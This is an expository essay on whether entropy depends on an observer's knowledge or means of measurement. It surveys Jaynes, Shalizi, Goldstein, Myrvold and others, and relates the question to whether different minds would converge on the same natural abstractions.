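When a gas expands from the left half of a box into the whole box, each of its $N$ molecules has twice as much room. So $W' = 2^N W_0$, and the entropy of one mole rises by $R\ln 2$, or 5.8 J/K. A machine that reliably returned the gas to the left half, with the same energy and without letting any heat out, would have to fit a phase-space volume of $2^N W_0$ into a volume of $W_0$. It could succeed for at most one in $2^N$ of the starting microstates, which is about one in $10^{30}$ for just 100 molecules.

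Knowledge doesn't appear in steps 2 and 3. In step 1, Jaynes described $W_0$ as a measure of both the experimenter's ignorance and their control, but the argument depends only on control, meaning the range of microstates the preparation can produce.

In step 4, $W'$ depends on which macrovariables the experimenter uses, but it leaves out their knowledge that the gas started in the left half. Given that knowledge, the microstate must be in the region that evolved from there, which is only one part in $2^N$ of $W'$. Jaynes counts the rest of $W'$ anyway, because he wants "all conceivable ways" of realising the final macrostate. So the final entropy he assigns is not the experimenter's uncertainty about the microstate.

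The argument also assumes that the experiment is reproducible. It shows that no reproducible process lowers entropy, but it doesn't explain why gases expand so reliably. The direction of time comes from the assumption that people prepare the beginning of an experiment and observe the end, not from Liouville's theorem, which works equally well backwards in time.

Jaynes added that the system must start in complete thermal equilibrium, a condition he thought others had neglected. Spin echoes show why. In an experiment that Hahn published in 1950, a radio pulse makes atomic nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets, turn in step. They gradually drift out of step until their combined magnetism disappears. After another pulse they drift back into step and the magnetism returns, as if runners spread out around a track all turned round at a whistle and reached the starting line together. Someone who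 measured only the magnetism while it was zero would think the sample was thoroughly disordered. To predict the echo, they would have to know what had happened to the sample earlier. Jaynes concluded that knowledge of the past can partly make up for ignorance of the present microstate.

### An observer whose entropy never rises

If knowledge of the past is relevant, an ideal observer ought to use it. Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, shows that an observer who does so will never see entropy rise on average. He makes three assumptions:

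- The laws of motion are reversible, so two different microstates never turn into the same one.
- The observer updates probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
- The thermodynamic entropy of the system is the observer's uncertainty about its microstate.

Let $S_0$ be the entropy at the start. Motion of the kind that Liouville's theorem describes doesn't change it, because the observer can work out where the laws carry each microstate. Then the observer measures some macrovariable $M$. Learning something can't increase uncertainty on average, so if $X_1$ is the microstate at that time,

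$$\langle S_1\rangle = H(X_1 \mid M) \le H(X_1) = S_0.$$

In a simple example, three coins sit on a turntable behind a screen, with a window that shows one coin. Each minute the turntable moves the next coin to the window. At first there are eight equally probable arrangements, so the observer's entropy is 3 bits. Each look at a new coin lowers it by 1 bit, so it reaches zero after three looks. It stays constant while the turntable moves.

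The "on average" is necessary because a single unreliable measurement can be misleading. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a coin shows heads, and then gets a glimpse that is right 80% of the time. If the glimpse suggests tails, their entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. But it falls if the glimpse suggests heads, which is more likely, and the average entropy after the glimpse is 0.36 bits.

The argument also works for an observer who learns only some facts about the gas. If they measure only the total energy of an isolated gas, they learn nothing after the first precise measurement, because the energy never changes. The entropy of the probabilities they assign then stays constant, even if the gas starts far from equilibrium and its thermodynamic entropy rises a great deal.

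In his blog post, Shalizi drew consequences such as ice cubes forming in glasses of water, milk unstirring itself from coffee, and corpses sitting up and writing books. These examples make the argument sound stronger than it is, because the ideal observer would not predict any of them. The observer's probabilities come from the correct laws of motion, so they would expect the milk to mix. The problem is that the quantity they call entropy stays constant or falls while the thermodynamic entropy rises.

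### The ways out

Shalizi examines what happens if we give up each assumption in turn. He rejects giving up reversible motion because the problem was to explain irreversible behaviour from reversible laws, and dropping those laws would avoid the problem. Dropping them might not even work, because the motion would always have to create more uncertainty than the measurements removed. Otherwise, he writes, measuring a system closely enough would stop an irreversible process such as boiling.

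In the blog post, he is a little more hopeful about a related idea, that disturbances from a gas's surroundings might raise the observer's entropy, since no real gas is perfectly isolated. They probably would if the observer didn't keep track of them. But as Goldstein and colleagues point out, heat would flow from hotter parts of a system to cooler ones even if the system were perfectly isolated. Outside disturbances therefore can't be the whole explanation.

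Another option is to give up Bayesian updating. On Shalizi's reading, Jaynes had already done this in his argument for the second law. Jaynes finds the maximum-entropy distribution for the first measurement, lets it evolve, and calculates the new expected value of the macrovariable. He then finds the maximum-entropy distribution for that new value *alone*. Its entropy is at least as high as before, because the evolved distribution also has that expected value. For the expanding gas, it is higher by 5.8 J/K per mole.

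But if the observer keeps both constraints, fewer distributions satisfy them, and the greatest possible entropy can't be higher than it was with the first constraint alone. The rise in entropy comes entirely from dropping the first measurement. Shalizi finds no justification for dropping it in a theory that requires people to use all their information, especially since Jaynes insisted on using the past to explain spin echoes.

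One could defend leaving out the earlier measurements because, for an ordinary gas, they hardly affect any prediction and would make the calculation impractically long. Shalizi replies that whether the past can be ignored depends on how the molecules move, and the Bayesian approach was supposed to make such details unnecessary. He also argues that, under this defense, an observer with a faster computer could keep the past in the calculation for longer, and the gas would then have a lower entropy. He compares this observer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who lowers the entropy of a gas by sorting its molecules, but this observer only has to watch and calculate.

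Shalizi prefers to give up the assumption that thermodynamic entropy is anyone's uncertainty. Entropy would instead be the logarithm of the volume compatible with the present macrostate. He notes that people who do this can still hold that probabilities are degrees of belief.

*Bayesian thermodynamics, measurements and the arrow of time* (2013) argues that the second law applies only to closed systems, and a system that somebody keeps measuring isn't closed. The observer is then an ordinary Maxwell's demon, so a fall in the entropy of the gas shouldn't be surprising. This may explain why the entropy falls when the observer measures the gas, but not why it doesn't rise between measurements. If the observer measures a gas once and then leaves it alone for an hour while it expands, the entropy of the observer's probabilities is exactly the same at the end of the hour as at the start, but the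 thermodynamic entropy has risen. Shalizi considered the related idea that storing the measurements might raise entropy somewhere else, and answered that this wouldn't stop the entropy of the gas from falling.

*Thermodynamics as Approximate Bayesian Inference* defends a Bayesian view but accepts that exact updating doesn't raise entropy. On its account, thermodynamics describes a system by a few parameters, such as temperature. After each step of the motion, these parameters can no longer describe the exact distribution, so we replace it with the maximum-entropy distribution that has the same expected values. This replacement raises the entropy. If the parameters could describe every distribution exactly, we would never need to replace one, and entropy would never rise.

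This is probably the best account of what Jaynes was doing, and it fits the role of $W'$ in his argument. But accepting it means largely conceding Shalizi's point, because the entropy that rises is the uncertainty of a hypothetical person who knows only the *present* macrovariables, regardless of what real observers remember.

Suppose that one gas has expanded from the left half of its box and another from the right half of an identical box. Their sets of possible microstates don't overlap, because reversible motion never merges them. An ideal observer who remembers where each gas started will therefore assign them different distributions. Yet both distributions lead to practically the same predictions about pressure, temperature and everything else that people normally measure. We can forget where an ordinary gas started because that information no longer affects its macrovariables. In the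 spin-echo experiment, the spins' starting state still affects the macrovariables, so forgetting it would be a mistake. This difference comes from the physics, including what an experimenter's pulses can do to the spins.

### What most samples look like

Maximum entropy can also be justified without relying on ignorance. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* does this with the theory of large deviations, the branch of probability that studies how quickly unusual results become rarer as samples grow. The central result here is Sanov's theorem.

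Someone draws $n$ independent samples from a distribution $P$ and records how often each value occurs. Call these frequencies $\hat{P}_n$. The relative entropy

$$D(Q\|P) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

is zero if the distributions $Q$ and $P$ are the same and positive if they differ. Sanov's theorem states that, for a set $A$ of possible frequencies (apart from some technical conditions),

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln \Pr(\hat{P}_n \in A) \;\to\; -\min_{Q\in A} D(Q\|P).$$

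So the probability of getting frequencies close to $Q$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD(Q\|P)}$. For a fair die, the smallest relative entropy to $P$ of any frequencies that average 4.5 is 0.178. The probability that 1,000 tosses average 4.5 or more is therefore below $e^{-178}$, or about one in $10^{77}$.

Among long runs that average 4.5, the frequencies with the smallest relative entropy to $P$ are by far the most probable. If $P$ is uniform, these are the maximum-entropy frequencies that Jaynes found by counting sequences (34.7% sixes), and they are the most probable regardless of what anyone knows about the die.

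The same mathematics applies to molecules. If each molecule in a box is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, then the relative entropy for having 60% of them on the left is 0.020. With 10,000 molecules, the probability that at least 60% are on the left is below one in $10^{87}$. So a person can be almost certain that the gas is spread more evenly than that without any information about a particular molecule.

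The canonical distribution also has a derivation of this kind, which goes back to Boltzmann. A small system exchanges energy with large surroundings, and their total energy is $E$. If the system is in a microstate $x$ with energy $\varepsilon$, the surroundings have $E - \varepsilon$ left. Give equal weight to equal volumes of phase space for the two together. The probability of $x$ is then proportional to the volume that remains available to the surroundings. If these are a gas of $N$ single atoms, that volume grows as $E^{3N/2}$, so

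$$p(x) \propto \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{E}\right)^{3N/2} \approx e^{-\frac{3N}{2E}\varepsilon}.$$

Since the average energy per atom is $\tfrac{3}{2}k_BT$, the factor $3N/2E$ equals $1/k_BT$, which is the $\beta$ that Jaynes found by maximising entropy. Here it describes how quickly the range of states available to the surroundings shrinks as they give up energy.

Sanov's theorem doesn't determine $P$, the distribution behind the samples. In this form, the theorem assumes independent samples, and it leads to maximum entropy only if $P$ is uniform. If a die is loaded to land only on two, four and six, equally often, then runs that average 4.5 will contain about 47% sixes instead of the 34.7% expected from a fair die. In Jaynes's account, a person who doesn't know about the loading can reasonably answer 34.7%, but in the large-deviations account that answer is wrong, because $P$ has to match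 how the die behaves.

For a gas, $P$ is Boltzmann's postulate that probability is proportional to phase-space volume. It isn't obvious what this probability means for a single box of gas in a deterministic world, since nobody drew its microstate at random.

### The entropy of a single gas

Goldstein and colleagues begin with this problem. Every classical gas has a definite microstate $X$, they argue, but it doesn't "have" a probability distribution. They therefore define entropy for the microstate:

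$$S(X) = k_B\ln \operatorname{vol}\Gamma(X),$$

where $\Gamma(X)$ is the set of all microstates that look macroscopically the same as $X$. Once someone has chosen the macrovariables and how precisely to measure them, each gas has an entropy, whether or not anybody knows what it is.

They illustrate the difference with an isolated room that contains a battery-powered heater. Nobody outside knows whether it is on. Ten minutes later, the room's entropy is either still at its original value $S_1$ or at a higher value $S_3$. Someone who thinks that the two cases are equally probable has a distribution with entropy

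$$\frac{S_1+S_3}{2} + k_B\ln 2,$$

which is wrong in either case. A follower of Jaynes can reply that his thermodynamic entropy goes with the measured values of the macrovariables, and that nobody has read the thermometer yet. This is fair, but it again separates thermodynamic entropy from uncertainty about the microstate.

Their explanation of the second law uses the same geometry as Jaynes's. Macrostates differ enormously in volume, and equilibrium usually takes up well over 99.99% of the volume available at a given energy. When all the microstates in some smaller macrostate evolve, they still fill the same volume, by Liouville's theorem. The macrostates with lower entropy are too small, even combined, to hold more than a tiny fraction of them, so for most of the starting microstates, entropy doesn't fall.

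Jaynes assumed that every run of an experiment ends the same way, and this argument gives a reason why nearly all of them do. It is not a complete proof, because it shows that most microstates don't move to lower entropy, but not that they reach equilibrium in a reasonable time. Oscar Lanford proved the best rigorous result in the 1970s, but it covers only a very dilute gas of hard balls, for a fifth of the average time between a ball's collisions. Goldstein and colleagues think the same behaviour continues for far longer. They are almost certainly right, but nobody has proved it.

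A more serious gap is that mechanics works the same way in both directions of time, so for most microstates of a half-melted ice cube in water, entropy was also higher *earlier*. By this reasoning, the ice probably formed by itself a little while ago in a glass of lukewarm water. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) describes this as a threat of scepticism about the past, because statistical likelihood alone would make our records of a lower-entropy past unreliable. Goldstein and colleagues avoid it with their version of the *past hypothesis*, which assumes that the early universe had low entropy, as is usual, and also that its microstate was typical of its macrostate. They complain that talk about knowledge distracts people from this physical assumption.

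The ignorance reading has the same problem. Someone who knows only the present macrostate of the glass, maximises entropy and reasons backwards will also conclude that the ice formed by itself. They can add that they remember taking it out of the freezer, but their reasoning is circular if they trust that memory because entropy was lower in the past and believe that entropy was lower because of memories like this one. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, the H theorem* (2025) warns that arguments about the past hypothesis, the second law and the reliability of data are often circular in this way.

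A microstate is typical if it behaves as most of the others in its macrostate do, which doesn't require that anyone chose the universe's microstate at random. Goldstein and colleagues compare this to the digits of $\pi$, which look random, as they do for most numbers between 3 and 4, even though nothing about $\pi$ is random. Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer make the stronger claim that there is one correct probability distribution over the universe's initial microstates. Goldstein and colleagues think we don't need one, because any two measures that aren't too different will agree about what holds for nearly all microstates. We still have to choose a reference measure, but the exact choice matters less.

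People also choose the macrovariables, and Wallace objects that this makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective as well. Goldstein and colleagues admit that it has an "anthropomorphic" element, but argue that it gives an objective answer to a question that interests humans, and that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows. The arbitrariness does seem to matter less when the choice is how finely to measure a given variable, but not when it is whether to include a new one. In Jaynes's story about the two kinds of argon, the disagreement about entropy was 5.8 J/K per mole, so it grows in proportion to the amount of gas.

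In *Entropy and knowledge*, an entry in his online guide to theoretical physics, Neumaier rejects Jaynes's conclusion from such cases. Engineers calculate the entropy of a glass of water from its temperature, pressure and volume, and nobody's knowledge appears in the formula. If someone leaves out a variable that matters, he argues, they have used a bad model. When a person gets the energy of a damped oscillator wrong by leaving out the damping, we don't conclude that energy depends on knowledge. This argument fits someone who ignores deuterium in a sample that contains an unusual amount of it. It fits the argon less well, because before the discovery of Whifnium the simple model agreed with every experiment that anyone could do. Neumaier also defines a physical system partly by the quantities that people can observe in it, so a coarser description describes a different system. Jaynes likewise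 assigned entropy to a physical system together with a list of macrovariables, so the two disagree less than it seems.

Goldstein and colleagues' approach gives natural abstraction some of the probabilities it needs without relying on an observer's ignorance. If we weight the microstates within a macrostate by volume, we can ask whether the details of two distant chunks of gas are independent for nearly all practical purposes, which is close to Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition. But this volume measure compares microstates that share a macrostate, so it gives no probabilities for the different temperatures the gas might have had. The visitor and the lifeguard at the swimming pool disagreed about those probabilities, and the Telephone Theorem needs them too. The air can carry information about a toaster's temperature only if the toaster might have had a different one, and the probabilities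 of those other temperatures have to come from either the frequencies among many toasters or somebody's uncertainty about this one.

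## Is dependence on what can be measured and controlled a dependence on an observer?

A passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour through a train travelling at 100. Her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. She has no speed until we choose what to measure it against, but once we have chosen, her speed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Someone standing on the platform will agree with her about both numbers.

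Entropy may be relative in the same way as speed. In Jaynes's argon example, two observers assigned the gas different entropies, and only one had selective pistons. If we specify the equipment, as we specify the train or the track when we give a speed, the entropy might be a plain fact about the argon. This view lies between the claim that entropy is in somebody's mind and the claim that it belongs to the gas alone. If this view is right, natural abstractions could depend on instruments and still be as objective as speeds.

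### Maxwell's notebook

James Clerk Maxwell, one of the founders of statistical mechanics, held a view like this in the 1870s. In *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, Myrvold (2011) reconstructs Maxwell's view and argues that nobody has refuted it.

The view begins with the difference between heat and work, which the second law depends on. Heat can't pass from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change, but energy in general can. If an insulated piston separates two gases, the gas at higher pressure compresses the other and gives it energy as work, even if the higher-pressure gas is colder. Yet both kinds of transfer consist only of molecules colliding with other molecules.

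Maxwell thought the difference between work and heat lay in what we can keep track of. When a piston moves, enormous numbers of molecules move together, and we can direct their energy. When heat flows, each molecule moves in its own way, and the energy becomes the kind "we cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure". He compared this to a neatly written notebook, which looks confused to other readers but not to its owner, who understands all of it, or to someone who can't read. Similarly, the notion of wasted energy occurs only to beings like us, who can direct some energy but not all of it. It would not occur to a being that could make no use of energy, or to one that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment.

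Maxwell wrote that confusion exists "only in relation to the mind which perceives" things. Myrvold, a philosopher of physics, emphasises an agent's *means*, or whatever it can use to gather information about a system or manipulate it. He calls heat, work and entropy *means-relative*, and thinks calling them subjective would be misleading because the limits on an agent's equipment are physical. Maxwell also applied the idea to gases. He wrote that when we call two gases the same, we mean that no known reaction distinguishes them, and he noted that someone may later find a way to separate them. Jaynes's example of two kinds of argon illustrates this possibility.

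### Entropy relative to a list of manipulations

Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔcs*, whose title borrows Maxwell's abbreviation for thermodynamics, turns the idea into a definition. We choose some variables to treat as adjustable, such as the position of a piston, and a class $\mathcal{M}$ of manipulations, which may include putting the system in contact with large bodies at fixed temperatures (heat reservoirs). For each manipulation that takes the system from state $a$ to state $b$, we divide the heat it receives from each reservoir by that reservoir's temperature, and add up the results. The entropy difference is the smallest number that none of these sums exceeds:

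$$S_{\mathcal{M}}(a\to b) = \text{least upper bound of } \sum_i \frac{Q_i}{T_i} \text{ over the manipulations in } \mathcal{M}.$$

Suppose that a mole of gas, in contact with a single reservoir, doubles its volume and then returns to its original volume. The definition gives different values for different classes of manipulation:

| What $\mathcal{M}$ allows | Expansion (J/K) | Compression (J/K) | Round trip (J/K) |
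|---|---|---|---|
| Only removing a partition | 0 | impossible | none |
| A piston that moves in one jump, against the gas's final pressure | +4.2 | −8.3 | −4.2 |
| A piston that moves as slowly as we like | +5.8 | −5.8 | 0 |

In the middle row, the expanding gas does work of $RT/2$ and takes in that much heat, while compressing it again takes work of $RT$. In Myrvold's version of the second law, the total for a round trip can never be above zero. We can treat the entropy difference as the difference between a number belonging to $a$ and a number belonging to $b$ only when every round trip totals exactly zero. So if we can control the piston only crudely enough, the gas has no entropy in the usual sense, but every value in the table is still a fact that anyone can check by measuring heat. Myrvold writes that we may choose the variables, but "nature chooses the response".

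The manipulations don't have to be ones that people can carry out. Climate scientists vary volcanic emissions in their models to see what effect they have, though nobody can control a volcano. A class of manipulations can also include ones too delicate or too slow for any human to perform.

Mixing two substances raises the entropy relative to the class only if something in the class acts differently on them. If two gases differ in colour but nothing in the class can push one without pushing the other, mixing them does not raise that entropy, even though anyone can see them mix. Paint is a liquid full of tiny blobs, and perhaps no two blobs contain exactly the same number of atoms. If every physical difference between particles mattered, sliding a partition in and out of a can of paint would lower and raise its entropy. Myrvold considers this conclusion plainly wrong, because nothing we do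 to paint handles each blob differently.

Some of this relativity is to physical surroundings and doesn't involve agents at all. The work available from a hot object, which Maxwell called its "available energy", depends on the surroundings as well as on the object. With ideal equipment, a kilogram of water at 60°C could deliver about 10 kilojoules of work in a room at 20°C, 24 kilojoules in a room at 0°C, and none in a room at 60°C.

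*Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines macroscopic states as those that someone can infer from the outcomes of macroscopic measurements alone. This definition, too, depends on which measurements we include.

### Three arguments that thermodynamics is about us

Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, ask whether any of this makes thermodynamics depend on human beings. Nobody doubts the theory's reliability, but they take seriously the worry that its quantities are *anthropocentric*, meaning that they would be different for other kinds of creature, as a flower looks different to a human and a bumblebee. They consider three arguments for this view.

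One argument, from Maxwell's notebook, is that if heat is energy in disorderly motion, and disorder depends on the beholder, then heat does too. Robertson and Prunkl reply that quantum mechanics can distinguish heat from work without mentioning order. A system's average energy can change because the rule that assigns energies to its states changes, as when the walls of a box move, or because the system interacts with its environment. The first kind of change plays the role of work, and the second plays the role of heat. The averages require probabilities, but these are quantum probabilities, which most people regard as the most objective in nature.

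The reply doesn't depend on a perceiving mind, but somebody still has to decide what is external. If we count the wall as part of the system, its motion no longer changes the rule, and what we called work becomes energy passing between two parts of the system. Myrvold makes this point about all adjustable variables. When astronomers calculate a planet's orbit, they can treat the sun as fixed or include its motion, and nothing about the sun determines which they do.

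Another argument comes from Maxwell's demon. Maxwell thought that no law of physics prevented us from sorting molecules as the demon does, and that we were just too clumsy. If he was right, the second law would depend on the state of technology. Robertson and Prunkl answer that people can now manipulate individual molecules, and the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed. They suggest that a demon's sorting would have to be offset by an increase in entropy elsewhere. According to *Landauer's principle*, resetting one bit of memory adds at least $k_B\ln 2$ of entropy to the surroundings. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute the proofs of this principle.

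Myrvold is more cautious. He argues that the traditional evidence for the second law comes from situations in which nobody manipulates individual molecules, so it is weak evidence about situations in which somebody does. He also points out that if dissipation means the transfer of energy to motions we don't track, Landauer's principle is true by definition and can't show which machines are possible. Experiments on single molecules provide some of the evidence he asks for. Robertson and Prunkl add that no one expects such devices to solve the energy crisis, but this only describes what physicists believe and gives no physical reason for it.

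The remaining argument comes from the Gibbs paradox. Alice has membranes that separate two gases and Bob doesn't, so they assign different entropies to the mixing. Here Robertson and Prunkl accept that entropy is *resource-relative*, because it limits the work someone can extract with a given set of operations, but they deny that this makes it subjective.

### The comparison with reference frames

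Their model is Einstein's special relativity, in which even the time between two events depends on a *reference frame*, a way of dividing spacetime into space and time. Suppose that a lamp in a spaceship flashes twice, 4 microseconds apart by the ship's clock, as the ship passes the Earth at 60% of the speed of light. Measured from the Earth, the flashes are 5 microseconds and about 900 metres apart. Light takes 3 microseconds to travel 900 metres, and

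$$5^2 - 3^2 = 4^2 - 0^2 = 16.$$

This combination of time and distance, the *spacetime interval*, is the same in every frame. The philosopher Robert Nozick understood objectivity as staying the same across perspectives, so on a strict reading of his account, the interval is more objective than either of the times.

Robertson and Prunkl reject this reading. All observers agree that the flashes are 5 microseconds apart as measured from the Earth. Giving the time and distance between the flashes in a stated frame describes the same facts as giving the interval, only less elegantly. They conclude that frame-dependent quantities are less fundamental but no less objective, and that the same is true of entropy once we state the resources.

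In *What Is Entropy?*, Savitsky (2024) draws a very different conclusion from much the same physics, saying that accepting a relative entropy implies that physics describes individual experience more accurately than it describes some objective reality. Savitsky also quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who has defined an entropy relative to what an observer can distinguish, as saying that "there is no absolute". Aguirre may be right that no list of variables is the absolute one, but it doesn't follow that physics describes anyone's experience, because when Alice uses her membranes to lift a weight, Bob can see it rise as well as she can.

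The comparison with frames is inexact, though. The passenger on the train and people on the platform can each convert their speeds into the other's. Robertson and Prunkl cite a result by Philippe Faist and Renato Renner that lets us recover Bob's description of a system from Alice's, but Bob can't recover hers from his. His description is the same for a box with the same gas on both sides and a box with two different gases, so he can't work out whether Alice's entropy of mixing is zero or 5.8 J/K.

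A bigger problem for natural abstraction is that different minds may use different quantities, even if all of them are objective. People on a train and people on a platform can agree about every relative speed and still use different ones all day. Similarly, each list of measurements and operations has its own objective entropy. Unless something limits which lists minds can pick, there is no reason to expect two kinds of mind to have the same concepts.

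### Variables that predict their own future

Shalizi and Moore look for the limit in how a system changes over time. Their method adds variables that help with prediction and drops distinctions that don't, and they make this precise by sorting histories of observations into states. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same state exactly when they lead to the same predictions:

$$P(\text{future}\mid h) = P(\text{future}\mid h').$$

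They call the results *causal states*. Each causal state gives the probabilities of the next one without any help from earlier history.

Asking only for variables that predict their own future would allow both the complete microstate and a single macrostate containing every microstate, which the system never leaves. The causal states avoid both extremes because they have to predict the particular variables that the observer started with, using as little information as possible.

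A calculation for a cubic centimetre of argon shows how much the choice can matter. At fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, the gas's internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Shalizi and Moore calculate that it takes 33.3 bits to specify the energy, and that 28.9 of them, or 87%, are relevant to its future over steps of a millisecond. The microstate takes $6.6\times10^{20}$ bits, of which only half are relevant to its future even over steps of a nanosecond. Over steps of a millisecond, almost none would be. They say that a coarser description *emerges* from a finer one if a larger fraction of its information is relevant to its own future.

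Keeping useless distinctions may also waste energy. Savitsky describes work by the physicist Susanne Still, who treats observers as physical systems with limited memory. Still found that observers use energy less efficiently when they collect information that doesn't help with prediction. A mind under pressure to save energy would then have a reason to merge states as Shalizi and Moore do.

These results rule out nearly all arbitrary ways to group microstates. But "Nature has no preferred questions", as Shalizi and Moore put it, and the observer still supplies the starting variables.

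### Letting neighbouring objects choose the variables

Locality might supply the starting variables without an observer. Every system has neighbours that respond to only some of its features, whether or not anyone is looking. We could start with the features that affect the neighbours and refine them by Shalizi and Moore's method.

A piston is a simple example of something a gas acts on. At ordinary temperature and pressure, about $2\times10^{23}$ argon atoms hit each square centimetre of it every second. Over a millisecond, the random variation in their total push is around one part in ten billion. The piston's movement therefore depends on the pressure and on hardly anything else about the gas. If the atoms were rearranged so that different ones arrived at each moment, the piston would go to practically the same place, whether or not anyone was observing it.

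The proposal may also help explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, while the direction of the molecules in a liquid crystal is useless for describing a magnet. Shalizi and Moore raise this question but leave it open. Part of the reason may be that nearly any two things in contact can exchange energy, so temperature affects what happens at nearly every boundary. Very few things respond to the direction of a liquid crystal's molecules.

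However, the piston ignores the details of the gas only if we describe the piston by its position. Its atoms recoil from every collision, so its microstate responds to much more than the pressure. We have used a macrovariable of the piston to pick out a macrovariable of the gas. Justifying that choice by looking at the piston's neighbour, perhaps a crank, raises the same problem, because we would also have to choose how to describe the crank.

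The best solution is probably to choose the variables of all these objects together. Pressure, piston position and crank angle form a closed set, in which each depends on the others and on very little else. Most quantities we could define don't belong to any small set like this. For example, the number of atoms in the left half of the box is always either odd or even, but this changes constantly and doesn't affect how the crank turns. Closed sets aren't unique, because the complete microstates of the gas, the piston and the crank also form one. The *Telephone Theorem* gives a reason to prefer the smaller set, since the details in the recoil of the piston's atoms will mostly be lost farther away. But that reason applies only to agents some distance away, and it is weaker for anything close to the gas or very small.

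Savitsky describes an experiment with such a neighbour, in which John Bechhoefer and colleagues hold a silica bead, smaller than a speck of dust, in a laser trap in water. The bead is so small that uneven knocks from the water molecules visibly move it. Whenever it jumps upwards, the researchers quickly raise the trap, and in this way they lift a weight. (The second law of thermodynamics still holds, because measuring and storing the information creates, on average, at least as much entropy as the lifting removes.) Different features of the water matter for a bead than for a piston.

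### Two kinds of agent beside the same tank

Two kinds of creature could live beside the same tank of water. One kind is large and slow and uses pistons and thermometers. The other is the size of the bead and reacts within microseconds. The large creatures need to know only the water's temperature, pressure and volume, but the small ones also need to know which way the water has just pushed them.

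The small creatures would still have a use for temperature. It determines how hard the knocks usually are, so knowing it would help them plan further ahead than the effect of a single knock lasts. They can estimate it by averaging over many knocks. The large creatures could also learn about individual knocks by building something like Bechhoefer's trap, as humans did. The two lists of variables are nested in this case, so anyone who has the longer list can work out the shorter one, and creatures that start with the shorter list can build tools to get the rest.

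Agents who take measurements at different time intervals also tend to have nested lists. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas with a fixed temperature and number of molecules. Someone who measures its pressure and internal energy only once a year can't use old readings to predict new ones, so Shalizi and Moore's method merges all of that person's states into one. Someone who measures every millisecond can use the fluctuations to predict later readings. The yearly observer makes fewer distinctions but isn't mistaken about the gas.

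The question is harder when neither list contains the other. Suppose that one kind of agent only deforms crystals of Rochelle salt, and another only applies electric fields to them. The lists converge in this case because deforming the crystal polarises it, and the crystal is stiffer when charge can't flow between its faces. The agents who deform it will eventually notice that the same push doesn't always have the same effect, and they will have to add an electrical variable to predict the result.

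In a place without Whifnium, by contrast, the difference between the two kinds of argon would never affect any variable that the uninformed observers follow, so their predictions wouldn't fail and they would have no reason to refine their list of variables. Physical interaction can lead observers with different lists to a shared one only where the variables on those lists affect one another. Agents who share an environment will usually encounter the same interactions eventually, but agents whose environments contain different materials, or who never probe the same features, may not.

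### How probable is each value?

Suppose both kinds of agent have settled on pressure. To calculate how much information two gauges share, they also need to know how probable each pressure is.

The piston's behaviour determines how it will move at one atmosphere and at two, but not how often tanks are at either pressure. In a factory where half the tanks are at each pressure, reading one gauge gives one bit of information about another gauge on the same tank. In a factory with identical pistons and gauges, but where only one tank in a hundred is at two atmospheres, it gives 0.08 bits. The proportion of tanks at each pressure is a fact about the factory's history. A single tank of unknown origin raises the same difficulty as the toaster.

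Causal states don't depend directly on these probabilities, because the method compares only what each history predicts. Two agents who disagree about how often high pressure occurs can still sort histories the same way. But the predictions themselves require a distribution over the microstates behind each history. Shalizi and Moore admit that they assume this distribution, and they doubt that maximum entropy can justify it. They cite Shun-ichi Amari's result that maximum-entropy distributions are the ones with the least statistical dependence between variables. They argue that if real distributions move towards less dependence, that is a contingent fact about the dynamics, not a universal principle of inference. They expect the justification to come from the rapid mixing of molecular motion and the assumption that the world's initial conditions were "generic".

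*On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics* (Myrvold 2024), a later paper, explains why this assumption does little harm for ordinary matter. Myrvold treats the statistical counterparts of temperature and entropy as attributes of probability distributions, but he insists that statements using them are still about individual systems, just as "it will probably rain tomorrow" is about tomorrow's weather. Thermodynamics applies in what he calls the *quasi-deterministic regime*, where a quantity is almost certain to be so close to its average that we can ignore the difference. The push on the piston is in this regime, which is why many different distributions over the atoms lead to the same prediction.

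One tank may be at twice the pressure of another, and no law of large numbers makes the pressure of an unknown tank almost certain to be near the average. Making probabilities relative to the available means of measurement and control does not help either. The visitor to the swimming pool could buy a thermometer as good as the engineer's, but until he used it he would still be much less certain of the temperature, even though they had the same means. Myrvold leaves open what the probabilities in his theory represent.

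### Is the remaining dependence harmless?

The means-relative view deals best with one of the places where an observer can enter, the choice of variables. Anyone can state which instruments and operations they are using, and anyone who adopts the same ones will find the same entropies. If one agent's list of variables includes all of another's, the agent with better instruments can work out what the other is describing. If different variables affect each other, agents who keep experimenting will have to include both. None of this requires agents to have the same purposes or the same kind of mind. The view also fits Wentworth's expectation that alien physicists would have the conservation of energy built into their predictions, because energy passes between almost all the things their instruments could interact with.

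The argument against calling this dependence harmless is that Wentworth expected a wide variety of minds to use roughly the same summaries, not just to be able to verify the same facts. Myrvold says that the choice of adjustable variables doesn't appear in fundamental physics and that somebody must add it. An agent's choice will depend on its size, its speed, the materials around it and often its goals. If Bob can understand Alice's concept after she hands him her membranes, that is a much weaker kind of agreement than if he had arrived at the concept himself.

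How much this dependence matters varies with the abstraction. Temperature affects so many interactions that very different agents would have trouble avoiding it. Fewer agents need the concept of a chair. Pushing one leg moves the other three as well, so the position of the whole chair is a useful summary for anything strong enough to push it, including people, dogs and robots. The legs move together because of the wood and the joints, and this is equally true for a bacterium on the seat, but the bacterium will never be able to move the chair and can get by with the moisture and temperature of the patch of wood beneath it.
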